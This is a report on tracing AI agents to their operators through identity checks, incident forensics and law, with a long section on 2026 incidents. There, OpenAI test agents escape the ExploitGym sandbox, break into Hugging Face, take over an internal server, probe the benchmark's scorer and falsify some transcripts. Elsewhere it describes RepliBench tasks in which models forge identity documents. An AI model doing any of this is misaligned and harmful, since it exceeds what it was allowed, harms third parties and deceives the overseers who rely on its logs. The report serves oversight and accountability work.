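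A verified name still has value once an investigation begins. The two men received sentences of nine years and of seven years and eight months. On the day the Justice Department announced the sentences, the State Department offered up to $5 million for information on other people in the scheme. An inspector who traces an agent to a borrowed account can likewise expect to find the person who lent it before she finds the operator, if she finds the operator at all.

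### An agent that invents an identity

An agent might also try to pass the check by itself, with a made-up name and a forged document. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this in 2025 as part of *RepliBench*, which uses 20 types of task to assess whether AI models could copy themselves across the internet without human help. In one task, the model had to produce a selfie and a matching photo of a fake identity card that would fool a simple KYC system.

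All seven models that AISI tested failed this task completely. They did much better at tasks with a well-defined interface, such as renting servers on cloud providers' websites and sending cryptocurrency. On 15 of the 20 types of task, the best model had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. AISI concluded that models would face significant barriers to using traditional finance "without human enablers", a term that describes people who lend out their accounts.

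The result is now old. AISI expected scores on the KYC task to rise substantially, because better image generators had appeared since the tests. In its later *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best success rate on 11 of the 20 types of task rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. The report gives no separate score for the KYC task, but models have improved a great deal since, so today's agents may no longer fail it. *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (ABC News, 2026) reports that AI models adopted fake identities to deceive people in cyberattacks that year, though fooling a person in conversation is a different task from passing a formal check.

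In February 2026, AISI reported that 14 text-only models posed about the same risk as a basic internet search when used for identity theft and two kinds of scam, according to MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026). AISI did not test agents in that study.

### How well commercial checks catch fakes

Whether an invented identity succeeds also depends on the product checking it. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) independently tested commercial products in its Remote Identity Validation Rally and set limits on how many fakes a product could accept and how many genuine users it could reject.

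Document checks did worst. Five of seven products accepted more fakes than the limit allowed, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One product rejected over 97% of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10% of the fakes. Results also varied between products for live-face checks, which look for attacks such as a mask or a photo held up to the camera. Only 4 of 18 products kept accepted attacks within the limit, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

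The table compares some of the stronger products. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* gives exact rates for three of them.

| Product | Type of check | Fakes accepted | Genuine users or documents rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microblink | Document | 0.88% | 3.15% |
| Incode | Document | 13.79% | 0.6% |
| Identy | Live face | 0% | 6% |
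| Paravision | Live face | 1.7% | below 0.5% |
| Idemia | Live face | 3.3% | 4.8% |

Products that match a selfie to a document did better. DHS tested 16 of them with 1,632 volunteers, and ten met every limit, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. But Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that, for the median product, false matches were 11 times as common when the impostor was demographically similar to the person on the document. Matching can detect someone using another person's document, but it offers little protection against a wholly invented identity, because a forger can put the same face in both pictures.

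Using several checks together catches more fakes. Suppose a bank uses a document check that accepts 13.79% of fakes and a live-face check that accepts 1.7%. If the two make their mistakes independently, a fake passes both 0.23% of the time, or about once in 430 attempts. But an automated applicant could make hundreds of attempts, and after 300 the chance of at least one success would be about 50%. Companies therefore need to limit repeated applications and, where the law allows, warn each other about them. Comparing the applicant's details with public records adds another obstacle, since an invented person should have no history.

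### Tests with generated images

The DHS results may not apply to AI-generated fakes. The fraudulent documents came from a DHS investigations lab, and Biometric Update does not describe them as AI-generated.

Academic tests are less encouraging, though they involve research systems rather than commercial ones. *Field-Localized Forgery Detection for Digital Identity Documents* (2026) tested a detector that examines a document's photo and text fields separately. Its equal error rate was 18% to 25%, meaning that it accepted that share of fakes when set to reject the same share of genuine documents. A simpler detector that looked at the whole document had an equal error rate of around 50%, no better than guessing. When set to accept only 10% of fakes, the better detector rejected 27% to 47% of genuine documents.

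General-purpose models are not a ready substitute. In *IDSPACE* (2026), GPT-4o correctly classified documents as real or generated only 52% to 59% of the time, even after seeing examples of each. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better.

Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, argues that the risk may be overestimated. He tried several publicly available image models and found that they imitated a document's general look but not the textures left by its printing methods and security features. He reports no success rates, and he judges the images by a forensic expert's standard. An automated check that uses only a phone photo may miss differences an expert would notice. Vinogradov himself cites media reports that forged documents from one underground service passed checks at crypto exchanges, although he doubts that they were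 made mainly with AI.

There is a market for forged documents. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of research on document forgery, cites a seller who pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 AI-generated documents worldwide. The number of sales does not measure how many of the documents passed an identity check.

The evidence on face checks has a similar gap. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* warns that a real-time face swap could pass both the matching test and the live-face test. To counter this, some checks ask the customer to make a random gesture. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tested such requests against two face-swapping tools in 108 live sessions and found that some gestures helped detection while others helped little or not at all. The study had only six participants, too few to give a reliable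 detection rate for any commercial product.

### Extending the checks to cloud customers

Several proposals would require cloud providers to check their customers as banks do. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed such checks for customers whose use of computing power could exceed a set threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further, proposing that providers log usage under verified identities, report suspicious activity and refuse large amounts of computing power to anyone unverified, and that regulators inspect their records.

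The threshold keeps the cost of identity checks down. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that the customers who matter for frontier AI are mostly a few large corporations, so providers could examine each one thoroughly. It also warns that AI could help people fabricate business documents, but that is a smaller problem when a provider has few customers to investigate.

These schemes target the training of large models and would miss most agents, because running an agent takes far less computing power than training the model behind it. An operator may need only an ordinary rented server, or just a laptop if the model runs on its provider's machines. A threshold low enough to cover agents would also cover small businesses and students, so the checks would become routine for millions of customers rather than thorough for a few.

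Model providers may be better placed to check identity, because they can see how long an agent has been making requests. A provider could let new customers start with an email address and a card, and verify their identity only when an agent had run for, say, 24 hours. This would match the inspector's rule much more closely than a threshold on computing power, but it would not affect operators who run an openly available model on their own hardware.

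### Asking customers about agents

Regulators could also require banks to ask whether an agent will operate an account. In November 2026, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) proposed letting banks ask about the immigration status and work authorisation of a business customer's owners, according to Biometric Update's *Treasury proposes immigration status checks in financial identity verification*. A question about agents could take a similar form.

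An operator who wants to hide an agent would answer no when asked whether one will use the account. The question would still be useful, because a false answer is evidence of intent, which a web server's log cannot provide. Honest answers would give the inspector a list of accounts to set aside or examine. But an answer can go out of date, since a customer might start using an agent two years after opening the account.

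National Law Review suggests that banks present their terms on agents when a customer registers a new device, and that staff record the agent's name and provider when a customer withdraws an agent's access. Device registration is also a better time than account opening to ask whether a customer uses an agent. A separate login for each agent, with its own permissions and limits, would be better still, because the bank would have a record of what each agent did and would not have to rely on the customer's answer.

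### Cost, exclusion and privacy

Regulators have already reduced some checks because of their cost. Since February 2026, US banks have not had to identify a company's owners again each time it opens another account, unless new facts cast doubt on the earlier information or the bank's own risk procedures require it. Requiring email and phone companies to verify every customer would instead add checks, and on accounts that bring in much less money than bank accounts.

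Checks also turn away people who have done nothing wrong. Even Microblink's product, the best in the DHS test at stopping fake documents, would reject about 31,500 of every million genuine ones. Other people lack the right paperwork. FinCEN's November proposal would stop company owners from using a type of tax number issued to people ineligible for a Social Security number, although they could use a foreign passport. Exclusion would do more harm if it spread to email, which people need to apply for jobs or open other accounts.

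Privacy is the hardest objection to answer, because identity records are useful for fraud. Goodwin reports that some bank customers have become reluctant to give their tax numbers because they fear data breaches and identity theft, and in July 2025 US regulators let banks obtain the numbers from third parties. According to Lyngaas, participants in the Wangs' scheme allegedly used background-check firms to choose whose identities to steal. If every email and phone company held copies of passports, a single breach could supply thousands of stolen identities, and the inspector would have more records with the wrong person's name on them.

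## Tracing suspicious activity to its operator in the incidents of 2026

An inspector investigating a break-in or a strange burst of traffic starts with the activity, rather than with a customer as in an identity check, and has to work back to whoever is responsible, often through companies that had no part in it. AI agents broke into several organisations' systems in 2026. The records of two of these cases, the attack on Hugging Face and the access to Australia's Medicare portal, are detailed enough to follow the tracing almost day by day.

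### From an anomaly to a name

Tracing an agent to its operator usually takes five steps.

1. Preserve the logs. The service copies its records before it repairs anything, because both routine deletion and the clean-up can destroy evidence.
2. Group related activity. Investigators look for events that share a network address, password, file or unusual tool. One agent may use dozens of addresses, and many agents may share one.
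3. Identify the infrastructure. Investigators look up who owns the network addresses and domains involved. The service's own logs may also name outside accounts where the visitor stored files.
4. Ask the provider. A hosting company can look up who rented a server and who connected to it. If the customer turns out to be another victim, the investigators go back to step 3 with the new addresses.
5. Match the findings against the suspected operator's own records. Both sides compare details that they recorded separately, such as stolen passwords or the times of requests.

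A match in timing is stronger evidence when the operator's systems are less busy. If an operator sends the service one request every 20 seconds on average, the chance that a request falls within a second of a given suspicious event by coincidence is about 10%. The chance that five events all match is about one in 100,000, assuming the coincidences are independent. But an operator that sends 100 requests a second would match every event, so the matches would not be evidence. A stolen password that appears in both sets of records is better evidence, unless it was also circulating publicly.

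### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, when agents escaped the test environment. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and several alerts taken together revealed the intrusion. The attack ran over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day, which suggests that staff may not have seen a warning until Monday.

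When the company published its notice on 16 July, it had worked out that an autonomous agent system, apparently built on a harness for security research, was responsible for the intrusion. Although the company was capable and had full access to its own logs, it did not know which model was driving the agents or who was running them. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

Hugging Face grouped the activity by running its own AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events, which it reports took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their providers' safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. An inspector who expects to analyse attacks should have such a model ready.

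*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a fuller timeline that Hugging Face published later. It covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters and begins on 9 July, two days before the agents entered the production systems. Hugging Face's own logs probably could not have covered those two days. The company reconstructed the actions by matching its own records to the agents' logs, some of which it had retrieved from an outside server that the agents were using as a base. An inspector would need legal authority to take logs from someone else's server. Without it, she would have to ask the owner, who might no longer have them.

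The outside server the agents used belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Modal's chief technology officer told Reuters that the customer had left it open to anyone on the internet. The agents also used login details already exposed online to store files in an account on another platform, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1" in its technical report on the incident. Investigators who treated the registered customers as the operators would have accused two bystanders. The connection records for the Modal server might have been more useful, since they could have shown traffic arriving from OpenAI's network.

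### How the two companies found the connection

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the attack on 17 July, as a customer asking whether its data was affected. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests inside OpenAI's research systems. Responders traced the requests to an ExploitGym run and preserved the files in the Organization 1 account. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials in its response to the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this reply as the moment OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

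OpenAI's report more cautiously treats the shared credentials as evidence of a possible connection. The case for a connection grew stronger because Hugging Face had come across the same Organization 1 account in its own investigation and had also found the hostname, or network name, of OpenAI's Artifactory server, which supplied software packages to the agents.

Hugging Face may therefore have had a clue to the operator's name before OpenAI suspected anything, although OpenAI's report does not give the date when Hugging Face found the hostname. An inspector who finds a company's hostname in a victim's logs should immediately ask the company to preserve and search its records, even if she thinks the company may be another victim. The hostname alone does not prove that the company was the operator, because an attacker could have hijacked the machine, as the agents did with the server at Modal.

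Hugging Face's public notice included no hostnames or account names. If it had, OpenAI could have searched for them on 16 July. But publishing such details can prompt an attacker to delete evidence, so it may be better to send them privately to the large AI developers.

OpenAI had earlier warnings that outsiders could not see. On 27 June, an alert led its responders to agents exchanging messages through Artifactory and using it to reach other systems. On-call staff decided the test could continue. On 5 July, another alert showed that agents had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory. OpenAI took the server offline and resumed cybersecurity tests two days later.

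Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. The June and early July alerts came before the break-in at Hugging Face, so they could not have identified it. But on 16 July, when Hugging Face described a swarm of agents apparently built for security research, anyone at OpenAI who knew about the alerts had good reason to suspect a connection.

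### What only the developer's records could establish

OpenAI also let outside researchers examine its records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at the company's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three had access to more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

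The researchers concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face could count actions and sessions but had no reliable way to convert these into a number of agents.

Hugging Face believed that the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions. From the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked. This distinction would matter to an inspector deciding whether an operator had ordered an attack, though it may not matter to a victim.

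Identifying the models also required OpenAI's records. An internal research model carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part. Outsiders had no example sessions from the unreleased model to compare with its behaviour, so an inspector enforcing a ban on particular models would have depended on OpenAI to identify it.

These records have weaknesses of their own. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the published report. It provided a fuller set of transcripts only after the researchers pointed out gaps, and a small fraction of the relevant activity was still missing. The researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not check OpenAI's account of its own investigation.

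In roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, agents had falsified some of the actions shown, though always on a small scale. An inspector should therefore compare transcripts with logs from machines the agents could not alter. This may exclude some of Hugging Face's own machines, since the agents gained full control of at least one.

### The Medicare portal

In the Medicare case, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a website run by Services Australia, a government agency, and the agency didn't notice. The site has statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the agent was researching spending on medicines during an internal test. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

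Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. The access took place early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States). OpenAI had documented it by 12 August, after searching billions of past test and training runs. According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company became aware of the incident after the Hugging Face attack.

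OpenAI reported the access on 10 September by emailing a mailbox for security tips from the public. Nobody at Services Australia looked at the message for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the site offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September.

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* and other reports put the delay in notification at 84 days. They count from the American date of the access to the Australian date of the email. Using either country's dates for both events gives 83 days. OpenAI did not know about the access for the first 54 days, and for the other 29 it knew but had not told Services Australia.

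OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, since a mistaken report would have wasted the agency's time. But the agency could have started preserving its logs after a preliminary warning. If it had kept logs for only 60 days, it would still have had them when OpenAI found the access but would have lost them by the time the email arrived. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* reports that OpenAI later accepted it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

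According to news reports cited in the released emails, OpenAI said in September that it would take at most 12 business days to publicly report incidents that needed only a minor investigation. If that period had started on 12 August, it would have ended on 28 August, 13 days before the email.

After the email, Services Australia staff used the agency's logs to check whether the agent had done more than OpenAI had described. The right search of those logs might therefore have revealed the access earlier. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will examine why its systems failed to detect the access. Even if the agency had noticed, it would still have needed to trace the agent. The network address might have pointed to OpenAI, or only to a cloud company.

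The agency also had to rely on OpenAI to learn which other services were involved. OpenAI's list grew to include a crime-mapping tool in New South Wales and a health reporting system in Victoria, and later a wildfire history service in New South Wales. An inspector given such a list should ask how the developer searched for incidents and treat the first version as incomplete.

### How long each stage took

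The table counts days from the first access to the affected service's systems. The Medicare dates are Australian.

| Event | Hugging Face | Days | Medicare portal | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents gain access | 11 July | 0 | 19 June | 0 |
| The service notices by itself | By 13 July | 2 | Did not notice | – |
| OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved | 20 July | 9 | By 12 August | 54 |
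| OpenAI contacts the service about it | 20 July | 9 | 10 September | 83 |
| The service confirms what OpenAI found | 20 July | 9 | 15 September | 88 |
| The public learns who was responsible | 21 July | 10 | 24 September | 97 |

The Hugging Face case probably moved faster because two investigations ran at the same time and had findings to compare. OpenAI publicly named itself five days after Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unknown party, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In the Medicare case, only OpenAI knew there was anything to investigate, so it alone determined how soon anyone else found out.

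### Cases with human attackers

In both of these cases, the developer was also the operator, but in others, outsiders used a developer's models in attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which a group linked to China had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 targets. The wiki entry *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)* summarises this campaign and describes another in Mexico.

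Because the group used Anthropic's product, the company could presumably connect activity against different targets through the group's accounts. Each target would have seen only the activity against itself. Linking the group to China would presumably have needed evidence beyond the accounts.

In the Mexican case, one operator used two AI platforms against nine government targets for about seven weeks. Gambit Security, an outside firm, disclosed the campaign in late February 2026 after recovering materials that belonged to the attacker. The attacker had divided the work between the two platforms, so perhaps neither AI company saw the whole campaign. The wiki entry, a secondary account, attributes the campaign to a single operator but doesn't link that person to a state.

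The Medicare access and the espionage campaign became known through the developer. Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems but needed OpenAI's records to identify who was behind it, and the Mexican case depended on the attacker's materials. No affected service in these four cases is known to have identified the operator from its own logs alone.

Four cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and they are not a random sample. A case becomes public only if someone notices it and someone discloses it, so operators who stayed silent and were never traced are missing. Intrusions during a developer's own tests are also easier to reconstruct than most, because the developer has the agents' transcripts. The typical delay across all incidents could therefore be much longer than the delays in the table.

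Investigators can also mistake separate incidents for one campaign when they are publicized in the same weeks. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later described incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular as separate from the Hugging Face attack. An inspector needs evidence of shared accounts, credentials or machines before attributing two incidents to one operator.

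### When the operator is unknown or unwilling

If the agent ran on a model provider's servers, an inspector who doesn't know the operator's name can still ask the large providers to search their records for a specific trace, such as a stolen credential or the name of a file the agent left behind. A provider that finds a match can look up the customer's account. If no provider finds a match, the agent may have used a model on its operator's own hardware, or a provider may have deleted the record or searched badly.

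Without a model provider's help, the inspector has to follow the connections from one intermediary to the next, and can lose the trail at any of them. If the trail passes through four servers, and each owner has a 70% chance of still having the logs and being willing to share them, the chance of getting through all four is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. It would probably be lower if some of the servers were abroad.

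Even if the inspector traces the activity to a company, the company may deny responsibility or delete its records. OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face attack within a day of making the connection, and it reported the Medicare access when nobody else had noticed it. An operator that is deliberately breaking the inspector's rule would have little reason to admit its role or report its own activity. Without the operator's records, the inspector could perhaps still show that the traffic came from its machines, but she would have much less evidence of which model it had used or whether a person had approved the agent's actions.

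It therefore makes sense to secure the intermediaries' logs before contacting a suspected operator. Intermediaries such as Modal have little reason to protect an attacker, but they may routinely delete their connection records. Contacting the operator first would also give it time to delete its own records.

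## What the law requires agents to disclose and lets services inspect

An inspector can only ask companies for records that the companies were allowed to make, and the companies may need a legal ground to hand them over. If the law required agents to identify themselves, every site they visit would have a declaration in its logs. Without that requirement, sites have to recognise agents from data about all their visitors, and privacy law limits what sites may collect and share.

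### Disclosure to people, not to websites

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design the systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. A provider is roughly the company that offers the system under its own name. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this to agents. An agent should disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. If the provider can't predict whether the agent will deal with people, it should design the agent to identify itself wherever contact with people is reasonably likely.

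An agent buying headphones has to identify itself if it asks the shop's support staff about delivery. If it only fills in the checkout form, the duty probably doesn't apply, because software handles the order. The European Commission excludes machine-to-machine calls between AI systems whose outputs are not meant to reach people, but it also lists purchases among the tasks in which an agent might interact with someone, so the boundary is not entirely clear.

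Even where the duty applies, it may not help the inspector much, because the disclosure has to be one that people can notice. A machine-readable mark such as a Web Bot Auth signature would not satisfy Article 50(1) by itself. A notice in a support chat would, but it would not appear in the web server's log.

California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It prohibits using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a communication, if the aim is to encourage a sale or influence a vote. An agent that only buys headphones does not deceive anyone in this way. The law also defines a bot as an account whose actions are all or nearly all automated, which may exclude an agent that shares its user's account.

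China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require AI-generated content to carry a visible or audible label and a mark in the file's metadata, but they do not require an agent to identify itself as one to websites.

| Law | Does it cover an agent that only uses a website? | Who must comply | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Probably not | The provider | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (the lower of the two for small firms) |
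| California's bot law | Only if it deceives in the way described | Whoever uses the bot | None of its own; up to $2,500 per violation under the state's unfair competition law |
| China's labelling rules | No | Services that generate or distribute content, and users who post it | None of their own; other laws apply |

No law passed in 2026 appears to have filled this gap. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), published in August by the law firm Ropes & Gray, described growing interest in federal and state legislation on agents and advised businesses to watch for it.

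### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon tried to use anti-hacking law against an agent that didn't identify itself. Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that its AI products were not allowed to use the Amazon store. According to Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet's assistant.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation, and a similar California law. It accused the company of covertly entering customers' accounts and creating security risks. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to block Comet because agents "don't have eyeballs" to see its advertising.

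The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity was partly about whether an agent needs the service's permission as well as the user's. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that in March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. She ordered Perplexity to stay out of password-protected areas while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

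Perplexity told the appeals court that an agent shopping on Amazon acts no differently from a person using a browser (Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026)). On 4 August, the court lifted the injunction on a narrower ground. Comet's assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions, but only the user's browser contacts Amazon. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

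The ruling does not give agents a right to stay anonymous. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court as saying its holding covers only "access" under the CFAA on the facts before it. A footnote leaves Amazon free to control access through its terms of service. Such terms can be effective. In an earlier scraping case, LinkedIn lost to the company hiQ on the CFAA in the Ninth Circuit, but the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. According to Ropes & Gray, the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

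The reasoning also favours local agents such as Comet, which are the hardest to detect. Ropes & Gray warns that the result may differ for designs that don't act through the user's device, which would include cloud agents. A developer who wants to avoid CFAA claims therefore has a reason to build a local agent.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relies on contract law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December that a judge had narrowed the amended suit but allowed the claims about Comet's assistant on iPhones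 and iPads to proceed. The assistant may connect to Amazon differently on those devices, which would matter under the appeals court's reasoning. The courts have not yet settled whether Perplexity must identify Comet to Amazon.

In September, Amazon also blocked Meta's Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the agent. According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing. Muse does sign its requests, so the companies may disagree about what counts as identification. A law requiring agents to identify themselves would have to specify whether a signature is enough or whether the user-agent string must also name the agent.

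### What a site may collect to find agents

EU law has separate rules for reading data from a visitor's device and for using that data afterwards. Fraud prevention is a stronger justification for using the data than for reading it.

The ePrivacy Directive requires consent to read information from a device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user requested or only serves to transmit a communication. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, confirmed in 2024 guidelines that the rule can cover fingerprinting. A script that reads a visitor's screen size and fonts therefore generally needs consent unless an exemption applies, and none is specifically for fraud prevention. A shop could argue that a secure checkout requires the script, but it would struggle to justify running it on every page. In 2023, France's regulator fined the scooter-rental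 company Cityscoot €125,000, partly for using Google's reCAPTCHA without users' consent. The European Commission proposed a security exemption in November 2025, so the rule may have changed since.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers what the site does with the data. Fingerprints and network addresses count as personal data if they can single out a person. The site needs a legal ground to use them, often its "legitimate interests", and the GDPR's preamble lists fraud prevention as one. The site must also show that it needs the data and that the visitor's interests do not outweigh its own. Scoring a login for signs of a stolen account would probably pass this test, but recording every visitor's pointer movements for a year to count agents probably would not.

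Behavioural data are also subject to stricter rules if a site uses them to recognise a particular person. A bank can use typing rhythm to tell software from people without identifying anyone, but if it uses the rhythm to confirm that the customer herself is typing, the GDPR treats it as biometric data. Legitimate interests are then not a sufficient legal basis, and the bank would usually need her explicit consent. An inspector who asks whether an account's owner was typing, rather than just whether a person was, may therefore be requesting data that the bank could not lawfully create.

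### Sharing the data

A company needs a legal ground to share personal data, and the new use must normally be compatible with the original purpose. Network firms often handle visitor data on behalf of each website, so they would need their own legal ground to combine it for their own purposes. These rules still apply when a firm replaces names or addresses with codes that it can link back to people.

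Fingerprints of cloud agents are easier to share than those of local agents because they describe the provider's machines. A local agent's fingerprint describes its user's machine, so a shared list of these fingerprints could also identify users.

Specific laws can permit more information sharing. From July 2027, EU rules will let banks exchange some customer information in partnerships against money laundering. No similar law seems to exist for finding AI agents.

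EU law also limits what a company can share with a government inspector. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that a private company cannot, in principle, rely on legitimate interests to collect and share data for fighting crime, because this is unrelated to its business. It can collect and share such data where the law obliges it to. Under the GDPR's preamble, a company can still report a possible crime in an individual case, and authorities should request data in writing, give reasons, and not ask for a whole filing system.

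### One shop's fraud records

Suppose an online shop in the EU runs a script at login and checkout to catch stolen accounts. The script flags an account that has been active day and night for three days, with no sign of human typing. The owner recognises every order, so the shop finds no fraud. The inspector wants the shop's records to check whether the owner broke a rule against agents that run for days without approval. The table shows how EU law would probably apply, assuming the shop collected the data lawfully.

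| Action | Probable position |
|---|---|
| The shop reports this account on its own initiative | Possibly lawful, if breaking the rule is a crime |
| The shop routinely sends the inspector every flagged account | Unlawful unless a law requires it |
| The inspector orders the shop to hand over this account's records for the three days | Lawful, if a statute gives her this power and the request is proportionate |
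| The inspector demands a year's records for every flagged account | Probably excessive, since many of the visitors may be people |
| The shop tells her how many sessions lasted over 24 hours | Usually lawful, because the count identifies nobody |
| The shop keeps typing data longer in case she asks for it | Unlawful unless a law requires it, because fraud prevention no longer justifies keeping the data |

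Even if the shop can lawfully hand over the records, they may lack the information the inspector needs. If the shop kept only a fraud score, for example, the score would not show whether the owner had approved the agent's steps. If the shop had run the script without the required consent, a court would have to decide under national law whether the inspector could use the evidence.

### Whether every agent should have to identify itself

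Amazon argues that agents should identify themselves because a business should be able to decide which services act on its customers' behalf. A shop cannot make that decision about agents it does not recognise. An Amazon spokesperson quoted by Constantin compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

A general duty for agents to identify themselves would also help the inspector because a breach could be easier to prove. She would only have to show that the visitor was an agent and had not declared itself, whereas she may need the operator's own records to prove that an agent ran for three days without approval. Identifying a local agent can still be difficult, but behavioural data from the site might be enough.

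The main objection to having agents identify themselves is that sites can then easily block them, perhaps for reasons that have little to do with security. Amazon, for example, sells advertising that agents may ignore. Judge Milan Smith wrote in the appeals court's opinion that an injunction against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice", MediaPost reports. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. Declaring an agent could also hint at a customer's disability, if that is why the customer relies on one.

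A general duty would also need a workable definition of an agent. If the definition is too broad, it could cover password managers that fill in forms or browser assistants that summarise a page and then offer to click a button, and people could break the law without realising it. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman raises a similar concern about websites' terms, since few people check whether they have permission before visiting a site.

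Operators with something to hide would probably ignore the duty, but that would give the inspector a second breach to prosecute. The risk of unfair blocking is a stronger objection. A law could forbid large shops from refusing an agent merely because it is an agent, while still letting them block agents that create a security risk. Shops and agent developers would then argue about what counts as a security risk, as Amazon and Perplexity already do.

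If a country introduces a disclosure duty, it makes sense to start with the companies that offer agents to the public. They are few enough to supervise, and they can build the declaration into their products. The duty would not cover agents that people build for themselves, including some that the inspector most wants to find. Extending it to those agents would also bring in small projects such as a student's homemade shopping assistant.

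## Services and countries that do not take part

A country's disclosure duty and an inspector's order for records bind only the companies within their legal reach, and an agent can often choose which companies it deals with. If a third of online shops use a detector, an agent can buy ordinary headphones from one of the others, however accurate the detector is.

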